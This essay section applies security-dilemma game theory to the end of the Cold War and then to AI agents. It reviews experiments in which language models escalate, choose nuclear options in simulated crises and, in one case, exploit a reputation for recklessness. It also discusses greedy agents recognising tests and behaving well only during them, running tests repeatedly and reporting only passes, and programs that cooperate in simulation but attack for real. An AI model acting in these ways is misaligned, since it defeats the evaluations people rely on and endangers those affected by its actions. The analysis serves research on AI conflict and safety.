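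Decline can also make peace easier without changing anyone's beliefs about motives. If a weaker Soviet Union could do less damage by betraying the United States, so that the American l fell from 2 to 0.5, the trust threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. A government with a mistrust of 0.36 could then cooperate without further reassurance.

A historian can separate the two explanations by looking for a period when American beliefs about Soviet motives changed but beliefs about Soviet power did not. Reagan's second term comes close. Yarhi-Milo reports that the American defence establishment thought Soviet military power was still growing while Reagan and Shultz were changing their minds about Soviet intentions. Soviet decline therefore does not explain their new view, though it may well explain why Gorbachev made the concessions.

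In *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato argues that both sides remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and never came close to trusting each other. In his account, the United States continued to compete until the end, and the Soviet Union stopped because it could not afford to go on. The warnings of Scowcroft and the intelligence agencies support this view. Reagan's public statements are harder to reconcile with it, and they were probably not just politeness, because he wrote about Gorbachev with the same warmth in private.

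Rosato's point about competition is stronger, since Bush kept nuclear deterrence as the basis of American defence policy. But a government can cooperate on many things while keeping weapons in case it has misjudged the other side, so continued deterrence shows only that some mistrust remained.

A related explanation credits American pressure. *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* contrasts Peter Schweizer, who argued that Reagan's strategy directly caused the Soviet collapse, with Raymond Garthoff, who argued that Western pressure prolonged both the Cold War and the Soviet regime. Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev, Dobrynin and the Soviet adviser Anatoly Chernyaev all denied that American military might had intimidated them.

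Soviet officials had reason to deny that American pressure produced the concessions, and American officials had reason to claim the credit. Minutes of Soviet leaders' discussions before each concession would be better evidence. If pressure was responsible, the minutes should show leaders conceding because they feared what the Americans would do next. If the leaders were trying to reassure the West, they should have chosen concessions in these discussions for their effect on Western fears. The timing fits neither explanation neatly. The Soviets left the talks in response to the arrival of American missiles in 1983, and made the concessions only under a new leader, while those missiles were still in place.

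### Personal trust and new ideas

Reagan gave much of the credit to his friendship with Gorbachev. He wrote of a "chemistry" between them, and Jack Matlock, his adviser and later ambassador in Moscow, said that Reagan and Shultz came to rely on their personal impressions. Shultz also trusted cheap talk, in the form of a private assurance from the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan.

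Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders often need to trust each other personally before they read each other's signals correctly. This reverses the order in Kydd's model, where the signal creates the trust. If Wheeler is right, officials who met their Soviet counterparts should have changed their minds sooner than equally mistrustful officials who saw the same concessions from a distance. Weinberger had less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz did, which fits this prediction. But he was also more hawkish to begin with, so contact may not explain why their views differed.

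Meetings alone were not enough. After meeting Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan still thought Soviet aims were expansionist. Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". A Bayesian can learn from a face-to-face meeting only to the extent that honest leaders make a better impression than liars.

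New ideas in Moscow offer another explanation for the concessions. One of Gorbachev's first decisions was to replace his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Shevardnadze, who had almost no foreign affairs experience but believed in reform. Tarasenko says that Shevardnadze made renouncing force central to Soviet policy from his first day in office. If documents from 1985 confirm this, the new ideas came before the worst of the economic crisis. But if they show that the leaders turned against force only as money ran out, decline is the better explanation.

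These ideas may amount to a change of type. Reagan thought so. In 1987 he said he had meant his remarks about the evil empire because "previous leaders" had followed a programme of expansion. If he was right, American mistrust in 1983 was accurate, and the early 1980s were not a tragic conflict between two security seekers. If earlier Soviet leaders had also wanted only security, the two countries may have passed up deals that both would have preferred to no agreement. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (Larson 1997) calls these missed opportunities. Only evidence about what the earlier leaders wanted can settle the question, because in both cases the Soviet Union was peaceful by 1988 and would have made the same concessions.

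A change of type does help to explain why Americans cared so much about elections and courts, which could outlast Gorbachev.

### How much one case can prove

Kydd chose this case knowing how it had ended and which concessions had impressed American leaders. That makes it easy to classify those concessions, and not the others, as costly signals. If Reagan had dismissed the INF Treaty, a defender of the model could have said that the treaty was too small to separate the types. In a fairer test, historians would estimate how much each step would have harmed a greedy Soviet Union before they looked at how anyone reacted.

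The rival explanations also predict much of the same history. Suppose someone thinks reassurance and economic decline are equally likely to be the main explanation, and that the observed events had a 60% chance of happening under reassurance and a 40% chance under decline. The case then raises their confidence in reassurance only from 50% to 60%. *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (Lebow 1999) argues that the near-exclusive focus on Gorbachev is too narrow, because the Cold War was already changing before he took office.

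Comparing several signals helps more than studying one success in depth. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War, including three troop cuts. He judges that American policymakers assessed the 1960 and 1988 cuts correctly but misjudged the 1956 cut, even though Moscow had promised to remove 1.2 million troops, more than twice as many as in 1988. The size of a concession is therefore a poor guide to whether the other side will understand it.

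Bowen's own explanation is that policymakers look for signs that a foreign leader is risking his political position, for example by defying his army. This is compatible with costly signalling if a greedy leader would be less willing to take that risk, but the risk falls on the leader rather than the state. Kydd's model treats each state as a single actor, so it cannot distinguish between a cut that weakens the Soviet Union and one that might lead to Gorbachev's removal.

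Yoder and Haynes note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states. Their laboratory test of Kydd's game could not reproduce the fears of a nuclear power, but they knew which players were greedy. The end of the Cold War lacks that advantage as a test, because historians still disagree about what the Soviet Union wanted.

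## How language-model agents behave in games of mistrust and crisis

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can make one play a game by describing the rules and asking for a move. They set the payoffs themselves and can prompt each model for a prediction before it moves, which historians of the Cold War cannot do with the leaders they study.

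*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight nations. All five models escalated in some form, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Some newer models stay peaceful in settings where others nearly always attack.

Counting attacks doesn't show what caused them. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, a security seeker does best by being hostile only if it believes the other side is more than 20% likely to be hostile. An agent that attacks when it puts that chance at 40% may be acting out of fear, in the sense that its expectations justify the attack. If it attacks when it puts the chance at 5%, something else must be the cause, perhaps its instructions, its assigned role or the human writing about war that it learned from.

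Three 2026 studies provide some of the evidence needed to tell these causes apart. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini play a simple game of attack or restraint. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied the beliefs of three smaller models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

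| Study | Runs | What agents know about the opponent's type | Beliefs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | 320 games | The prompt gives both sides the same ranking of outcomes | None |
| Payne | 21 games, 329 turns | A briefing describes the rival leader | Forecast of the rival's next move |
| Sobotka and colleagues | 800 games on opponents' types | Agents must infer it from past moves | Probability of each type, and how it changes |

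### Attack or restraint

In Chupilkin's game, each agent chooses in every period to attack or do nothing, and the game ends once an agent attacks. In the prompt, the best outcome for an agent is attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then being attacked while passive. A single period is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, so both players are greedy types.

The game may be a stag hunt when played over many periods. For example, if attacking a passive opponent yields 1.5 and an agent expects three periods of peace worth 1 each, the attack yields half as much as peace, so g is 0.5 on the standard scale. But the prompt gives no numbers, so an attack could come from either greed or fear.

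The table gives the share of games that ended in war, with 20 games for each model in each version. The figures for individual models follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% | 59 of 65 |
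| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents with public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 43% | 33 of 34 |

In games of known length, agents can have reason to go to war even without fear. Attacking is best in the tenth and final period whatever the other side does, so holding back in the ninth can't persuade the other side to hold back in the tenth. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking.

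When the length of the game was unknown, GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Attacking could also earn the best payoff, so a greedy agent would have attacked too, even though GPT-5's stated reason sounds like fear. Chupilkin classified 28% of the reasoning entries in this version as precautionary and 51% as attempts to cooperate. These shares mostly describe peaceful games, because those lasted ten periods, while most games with a war ended after one. If each decision produced one entry, 560 of the 666 entries came from games in which nobody attacked.

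There were 18 fewer wars with public messages, but the whole reduction occurred in the first period, before agents could read any messages, so the content of the messages can't explain it. Expecting to communicate may have made agents more cooperative, or the models may associate a description of a message channel with cooperation. Neither explanation matches the mechanism in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, where leaders learn something from hearing "hawk" or "dove".

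### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's agents assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. They had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats, which are much less drastic. Payne's count of nuclear use may also include some threats, because two of the options ranked above a limited strike are threats to attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents made its already extreme actions worse.

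No agent chose any of the eight concession options. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the prompts described harmful consequences of backing down. In one scenario, it would make the players' allies defect, and in another, it would invite challenges around the world.

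Under the rules, the side that escalated further also took territory from the other, and one state had the role of aggressor. A briefing called the rival leader's tolerance for risk "dangerously high". In one scenario, each side learned that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Even a security seeker who believed this would have strong reason to strike, so an attack could be a best response to fear, but that fear came from the prompt rather than from a spiral between the players.

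GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne thinks training had made the model restrained and time pressure overcame that restraint. But whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a losing player had little reason to hold back near the end. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the deadline.

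Different models behaved very differently in the same scenario, so the prompts and rules can't fully explain their behavior. In the alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

These differences don't carry over from one experiment to another, so they are poor evidence of fixed types. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game, but Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 "a calculating hawk". GPT-5 was the most warlike in Chupilkin's game, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in Payne's open-ended crises. The comparison is rough because the model versions may differ between the two studies.

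The accidents in Payne's games resemble the misread actions in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. In 86% of the games, at least one accident made an action more hostile than the agent had intended, and only that agent knew. Two security seekers can recover from such an event if the one that looked hostile knows how it looked, and Payne's agents could also announce that an accident had happened. Gemini instead wrote that it would exploit its new reputation for recklessness to protect its territorial gains. This made sense in a contest for territory, so it doesn't show what Gemini would do with a security seeker's payoffs.

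### Instructions, imitation and expectations

Some experiments include an instruction to imitate a person. The stag hunt in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, begins with a request that the model "act as a human player". A model that follows this instruction well might act with hostility because it predicts that a nervous person would.

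However, models don't consistently behave like people. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) used a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. In the repeated version, only Claude, playing without an assigned persona, started with roughly human levels of trust, sending over 60% of its money. The models' repayments also differed significantly from people's.

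*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt by holding the incentives fixed and varying only the language it is written in. The model advises the only nuclear-armed state in the final round of a crisis, so fear of a nuclear counterstrike can't explain a launch. The payoffs are the same in every language, so they can't explain any difference in launch rates between languages.

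Experimenters can also vary fear while holding other conditions fixed. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) placed 25 agents running Mistral Small in a simulated world and gave them private perceptions of threats. Realistic threats increased conflict between groups. Because the experimenters supplied these threats, the study tests how agents respond to fear, not whether they would come to fear one another unprompted.

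In an ordinary stag hunt, players form their own expectations about whether the other will defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes one that pays 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. On the standard scale, g is 0.5 and l is 1, so defection is rational only if the player thinks the other is at least one-third likely to defect. A riskier version, with l = 1.5, lowers the threshold to one-quarter. Models that behave differently under the same payoffs may have different expectations, so researchers have to ask for those expectations before calling one model more cooperative than another.

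### Whether beliefs follow the evidence

The models' forecasts in Payne's study help explain their hostility, because a best response depends on the chance of hostile action. On average, GPT-5.2 expected 43 points less aggression than it met, while Gemini expected 55 points more. Exaggerated fear may therefore have contributed to Gemini's hostility. It is a less likely explanation for Claude's, which included strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving it expecting only 6 points more aggression than it met.

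The scoring makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, but large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80. An agent that forecast exercises and then faced a full-scale assault would still be credited with an exact forecast.

Sobotka and colleagues tested beliefs about types more directly. Their agents played repeatedly against an opponent that followed one of two fixed patterns. The researchers asked each model which type it faced and trained a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that estimates the opponent's type from the model's internal activity. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' answers, so those answers may understate how much information about the opponent's type is present in the models' internal activity.

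The probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models in the easiest version, where the prompt described how each type played. Accuracy sometimes fell close to chance in the version most like the game of mistrust, where the types differed only in their payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues checked the models against Bayes' rule by comparing changes in the models' beliefs with the changes the evidence justified. They measured both in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the opponent is one type and not the other. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount early in the games, but too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct changes in internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

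An agent that changes its beliefs too little can prevent conflict in some cases and prolong it in others. Suppose greedy types act hostilely 90% of the time and security seekers 30% of the time. A hostile act should raise mistrust from 0.10 to 0.25, but an agent that makes only half the required change in log odds reaches 0.16, which is below the 0.20 threshold for hostility. An act of restraint should lower mistrust from 0.50 to 0.125, but the same agent's mistrust falls only to 0.27, so it remains hostile.

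*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) takes a more favourable view and treats language models as approximately Bayesian. The evidence it cites comes from repeated settings that don't change, which fits the good early results. But a rival that grows more afraid changes its behaviour as the game goes on, so that evidence doesn't cover this case.

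The models in the study by Sobotka and colleagues also failed to act on their internal beliefs. In about 95% of 1,000 games with random payoffs, a best response to those beliefs would have earned more than the model's actual play. This was partly because the models tended to choose whichever action was called "A". An experimenter who labels attack "A" could therefore mistake this tendency for hostility.

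Stronger models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. The opponents' strategies were fixed, so fear of the model could not make them more hostile. The study can therefore reveal reasoning errors that would matter in a security dilemma, but it doesn't show models creating one.

### Calibration

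An agent can respond to evidence in the right direction and still be badly calibrated. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare the probability an agent gives that its opponents are greedy with how often they are. Chupilkin did not ask for probabilities. Payne's agents rated their confidence only as high, medium or low, which is too vague for this test. Sobotka and colleagues compared beliefs with the truth and with Bayes' rule, but an agent can often identify the right type and still be far too confident.

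*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) presents a method for measuring how trustworthy a model assumes a partner is before the game begins. It uses a chain of repeated trust-game prompts whose results converge on the model's prior. To check whether that prior is accurate, a researcher would have to compare it with how trustworthy the model's actual partners are. A model that expects partners to behave like people might be well calibrated with people but wrong about other models.

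An agent's success at forecasting elections or prices would not be enough to show that it is well calibrated about a rival. Its private estimate rarely changes an election, but a rival may arm because it expects the agent to arm.

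## Which assumptions of these models hold for AI agents

AI agents might judge their rivals more accurately than national leaders do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that AI systems could process large amounts of information quickly, consider many possible outcomes and give calibrated estimates of their uncertainty. This could help them avoid some of the errors of judgement that Jervis described. But the paper also argues that conflict caused by private information stems from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not prevent it by default.

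### What calibration cannot do

Suppose two AI agents each have a mistrust of 0.25, with g = 0.5 and l = 2, and one in four such agents is greedy. Their beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but their mistrust exceeds the trust threshold of 0.20, so both arm even if both want only security. Better calibration can't prevent this, so each agent needs evidence that distinguishes its rival from other such agents.

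Even below the threshold, calibration doesn't determine whether there will be peace. If mistrust is 0.10, the game has a peaceful equilibrium in which 10% of agents are hostile and a second, hostile equilibrium in which all of them are. The same agents with the same payoffs would be perfectly calibrated if they forecast 10% hostility in the first equilibrium or 100% in the second.

An agent can also be right about how many rivals are greedy without knowing what its own rival has seen. With mistrust at 0.10, restraint stops being the best choice if more than one in nine peaceful rivals will arm because they have read something alarming about the agent.

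In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) applies ideas from the study of war to powerful AI systems. He separates greed from fear, much as Chassang and Padró i Miquel separate predatory from preemptive motives. He expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can make binding commitments, modify themselves and model one another. Each of these changes would affect an assumption of the security dilemma models.

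| Assumption | Does it hold for AI agents? | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Types are stable | Often not | Old evidence about a rival loses its value |
| Types are private | Only partly | Peace is easier, unless greedy agents can fake the evidence |
| Types are independent | Not for copies of one model | Peace between copies is usually easier |
| Both sides share a prior | Doubtful for different models, or for humans and AI | Conflict can take one side by surprise, and bargains can fail |
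| Each side sees the other's actions correctly | Uncertain | Mistakes can start conflicts, and fast agents make more of them |
| Striking first brings an advantage | Unknown for cyber operations | Peace is easier if attacks gain little and victims recover |
| Promises do not bind | Yes for now, perhaps not later | Peace needs less trust, but threats can bind too |
| Each side is one actor | Often not | One hostile part can start a conflict for the whole |

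### A test that half of greedy agents pass

Suppose the two agents with a mistrust of 0.25 take a test that every security seeker and half of greedy types pass. Out of 200 agents, all 150 security seekers pass, along with 25 of the 50 greedy ones. Mistrust of an agent that passes is therefore 25/175, or about 0.14. If both agents pass, restraint is worth 0.57 to a security seeker and hostility is worth 0.43, so peace is possible.

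Without the test, a security seeker's payoff is 0. With the test, if agents keep the peace whenever they can, its payoff is 1 against the 75% of rivals that are peaceful, -2 against the 12.5% that are greedy but pass, and 0 against the 12.5% that fail, for an average of 0.5.

Each agent must also know that the other has seen its result. Suppose the examiner sends each agent a private message with the other's result, and one message in ten gets lost. An agent that receives no message still has a mistrust of 0.25, so it arms. An agent that learns its rival has passed puts the probability that the rival is peaceful at 0.86, but there is only a 90% chance that the rival has received a message too. It therefore expects restraint with a probability of at most 0.77, which is below the 0.80 it needs to refrain from arming. Both agents arm, even if both have passed and both messages have arrived.

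Peace becomes possible if messages arrive at least 93% of the time. The examiner could also publish both results where each agent can see that the other has read them.

The test is useful only if at most 75% of greedy agents pass. At a 75% pass rate, mistrust after a pass is 0.1875/0.9375 = 0.20. Greedy agents could exceed this limit by recognizing the test and behaving well until it ends. If they recognize it half the time and pass half of the tests they don't recognize, 75% of them pass.

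To recognize a test, an AI agent needs some understanding of its own situation. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) cites evidence from 2024 that language models already understood their situation to a significant degree. But that evidence doesn't show how often a greedy model would recognize a particular test, which is what matters here.

A developer could also test its agent several times in private and publish only a pass. If the attempts are independent, 75% of greedy agents pass at least once in two attempts and 87.5% in three. Three attempts leave mistrust at 0.23, which is too high for peace.

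Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a general version of this problem, without reference to AI. A sender publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain from showing results selectively, the sender does worse than it would if it could commit to running only the first. Suspicion can therefore hurt an honest developer too. If rivals believe it made three attempts, its agent's pass reassures them no more than a greedy agent's would. An independent examiner that ran each test once could prevent this.

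Greedy agents may also have to do less harm to pass a test, which would give the test some value even when it doesn't identify them. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. Spoofers could adapt to evade better detectors, but their spoofing then became less effective.

### Inspecting a rival's code

A rival could in principle inspect an AI agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its code and the records of what it has done. If a security seeker could prove its type without losing anything by doing so, it would, and its rivals would conclude that any agent that kept its type secret was greedy. This process, which economists call unravelling, would remove mistrust altogether.

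*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how it can fail. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. An inspection would reveal both the army's strength and the location of the weak point.

Suppose, as before, that war is worth 0.6 to a strong country, and that the first country makes a single offer. If inspectors find that the second country is strong, the first will offer it 0.6, just enough to prevent war. But the first country can then attack the weak point, which costs the second 0.3. A strong country therefore refuses the inspection. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer, the strong country rejects it, and the two go to war.

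AI agents could face the same difficulty, because a rival that can read an agent's weights can also use them to find inputs that make the agent malfunction. A peaceful agent might refuse inspection for this reason, so refusal would not prove that it was greedy.

Inspectors also have to understand what they find. Goldstein expects the difficulty of interpreting AI systems to cause conflict between humans and AI. An agent's owner could also show inspectors one system while running another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output could help. A rival could run the agent's code on many invented situations to see what it does, but a greedy agent might recognize this test too.

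### Retraining, new instructions and growing power

A state's aims usually take years to change, but an AI agent's can change in an afternoon if its developer retrains it, its owner rewrites its instructions or somebody else takes it over. The agent's type may change while the weights stay the same, so testing a model reveals little about an agent that runs it with different instructions. Similar models behaved very differently in Chupilkin's and Payne's experiments, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

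Suppose an agent has passed the test, so its rival's mistrust is 0.14, and each later update has a 2% chance of turning a security seeker greedy. Mistrust rises above 0.20 after the fourth update, so an agent that receives weekly updates would need a new test about once a month.

But developers can also keep an agent's type more stable than any state's, because they can fix its weights and instructions, while a state can have an election or a coup. The agent's owner could also agree to give rivals notice of any change. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might limit the size and frequency of learning updates in the most important systems, though they aim to prevent unstable interactions between agents, not to preserve evidence about types.

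An agent that could modify itself might turn itself into a security seeker and let its rival inspect the result. This would reassure the rival only if the agent could not later change back.

Growing capabilities can change an agent's type even if its goals stay the same, just as a greater chance of victory can turn a security-seeking state into a greedy one. Goldstein thinks that AI capabilities may rise in sudden jumps and that AI systems may improve themselves, which would make it hard for humans and AIs to agree on lasting terms because each side would expect the balance of power to change afterward. He proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would protect a bargain much as a rising state's promise not to use its future strength would if the promise were binding.

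### Copies of the same model

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that one side's type gives no information about the other's. This assumption fails if two agents are copies of the same model with the same instructions. A security seeker that knows it is facing such a copy can infer that its rival is a security seeker too.

Even a 20% chance of facing a copy can be enough for peace. If a rival that is not a copy has the usual 25% chance of being greedy, a security seeker's mistrust is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is just low enough.

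Some decision theorists argue that copies of the same agent have another reason to cooperate. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as given. But an agent facing a close copy might treat its own choice of restraint or hostility as evidence that the copy will choose the same. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Suppose an agent thinks the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability r. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, restraint is worth r − 2(1 − r) and hostility is worth 0.5(1 − r), so restraint is better if r is above 0.71. A greedy type with g = 1.5 would also choose restraint if r were above 0.78. A high enough r would therefore remove both the fear and the temptation. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would reject this argument, because its own restraint doesn't make the copy more peaceful.

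Copies of a model can also fail together. If an update makes a model mistake ordinary network traffic for an attack, every agent that uses the model may become hostile at once. Hammond and colleagues warn that such problems could grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. But an agent that knows its copy makes the same mistakes can work out how its own action looked to the copy. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, this knowledge prevents a single mistake from causing permanent conflict.

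### Agents that start from different beliefs

The games assume that each side knows the other's mistrust. Two copies with the same training probably begin with similar beliefs about strangers, but models from different developers may not, so one may misjudge the other's mistrust. Suppose one agent has a mistrust of 0.10 and thinks its rival does too, but the rival's mistrust is 0.25. The first agent shows restraint, and the rival arms out of fear. The first agent loses 2 and will probably conclude that the rival is greedy, because it expected a peaceful rival to trust it.

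Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse information differently. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 1, war costs each side 0.1. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.6, and no division can satisfy both.

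A simulator that both sides trusted could remove this disagreement. Clifton develops Powell's idea that two countries that agree on their chances of winning could let a random draw decide who gets the territory. If the simulator gives one side a 60% chance of winning, the draw is worth 0.6 to that side and 0.4 to the other, whereas fighting is worth 0.5 and 0.3. However, whoever loses the draw gets nothing and would then prefer a real war. The simulator therefore prevents war only if the loser can't go back on the agreement.

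### Speed, errors and cyber attacks

Detailed logs might let AI agents see each other's actions more accurately than governments see each other's. If both sides can read the same logs, each also knows what the other has seen. But agents that operate online can hide what they do, and people can create, delete and run them from a distance. Whether misreadings become rarer depends on whether agents log their actions honestly and let their rivals read the logs.

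Even very rare mistakes can add up when agents act quickly. Suppose two agents interact once a second, each has a one-in-a-million chance of misreading the other each time, and any misreading starts a lasting conflict. Peace then lasts about 500,000 seconds on average, or less than six days.

High-speed trading shows how little time people may have to intervene. In May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found trading algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Exchanges can halt trading during a crash, and a similar pause could give the owners of two hostile agents time to check whether the first attack was real.

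Cyber operations could also increase the advantage of striking first. An attacker that knows of a flaw in its rival's software has a reason to exploit it before the rival fixes it. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyber attack more than cyber defence, conflict could require fewer resources, become more widespread and be harder to detect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the trust threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

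But software is also easy to copy, so an agent with backups in several places may lose little when an attacker destroys one. If backups reduce l from 2 to 0.5, the threshold is 0.29 even when g is 0.8, and the two agents with a mistrust of 0.25 could keep the peace. Clifton lists the balance between attack and defence among the things researchers still need to understand about a world with powerful AI, so it is too early to say which effect will be larger.

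### Programs that can keep promises

In the two-type game, a greedy agent can promise restraint and then attack, but computer programs might be able to make promises they can't break. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a solution that Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. If both submit a program that shows restraint when the other program is identical and is hostile otherwise, both get 1. If one player submits a different program instead, that player meets hostility and gets at most 0.

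Even a greedy type with g = 1.5 does best to submit this program if its rival does. Mistrust no longer matters, because the program holds back only against copies of itself, so a side that submits it need not fear being the only one to hold back.

Security seekers may need less than this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that one side's unconditional commitment never leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It can in a stag hunt, because a peaceful rival will respond to restraint with restraint. If one of the two agents with a mistrust of 0.25 visibly binds itself to restraint, it expects 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 instead of 0. It takes the same risk as a first mover whose rival sees its move correctly, which is worthwhile if its mistrust is below one in three.

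A weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that two developers who write slightly different programs with the same purpose will end up in conflict. Caspar Oesterheld's alternative cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without that small probability, which guarantees that the simulations end and the programs cooperate.

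DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this to private information. Their program reveals its owner's information and plays its part in an agreed outcome only if the other program does the same. In their example, a strong country could reveal its strength and its weak point to a rival whose program was bound not to attack the weak point. They prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives every type at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it, including outcomes in which nothing is wasted on conflict. The result assumes that both sides share a prior.

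The unconditional cooperation makes their program slightly exploitable. If the program cooperates unconditionally one time in a hundred, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Programs must also be unable to tell whether they are running in a simulation. Otherwise, a greedy player could write a program that cooperated in simulations and attacked in the real game, much as a greedy agent might behave well only during a test.

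These results assume agents have abilities that neither AI systems nor human institutions had in 2023, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton. Two years later, Hammond and colleagues wrote that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. An agent would have to prove that the code it shared controlled its behaviour. Developers would also have to coordinate, because independently trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

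Sharing code could also reveal private information before the other side had agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but not act outside the box. The copies would report what their programs had decided, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose.

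The ability to make binding promises can also make conflict worse, because an agent that can bind itself to restraint may also be able to bind itself to a threat. Clifton discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. In his version, a driver gets 1 for driving on while the other swerves, but both get −10 if neither swerves. AI agents might likewise rush to commit to threats before their rivals do. Monitoring could reveal an attempt to commit in time to stop it, but it could also encourage such attempts, since a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

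Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. This made retaliation more credible, but it left little chance to stop a launch that began by mistake. Keeping a person in control reduces that danger but may make the commitment less believable.

### Groups of agents and the comparison with states

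An AI agent may be one of hundreds of copies working for the same owner. If 100 copies each have an independent 0.3% chance of attacking a rival because of an error or an odd instruction, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will attack. A rival that can't tell whether the group meant to attack has to treat the group as more dangerous than any of its members. A rival whose threshold for arming is 0.20 should therefore arm even if it is certain that the owner is peaceful.

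Hammond and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that a group of agents could pursue goals that none of its members has. They call this speculative and say they know of no clear example among advanced AI agents. If it happened, inspecting the members one by one would not reveal the group's type.

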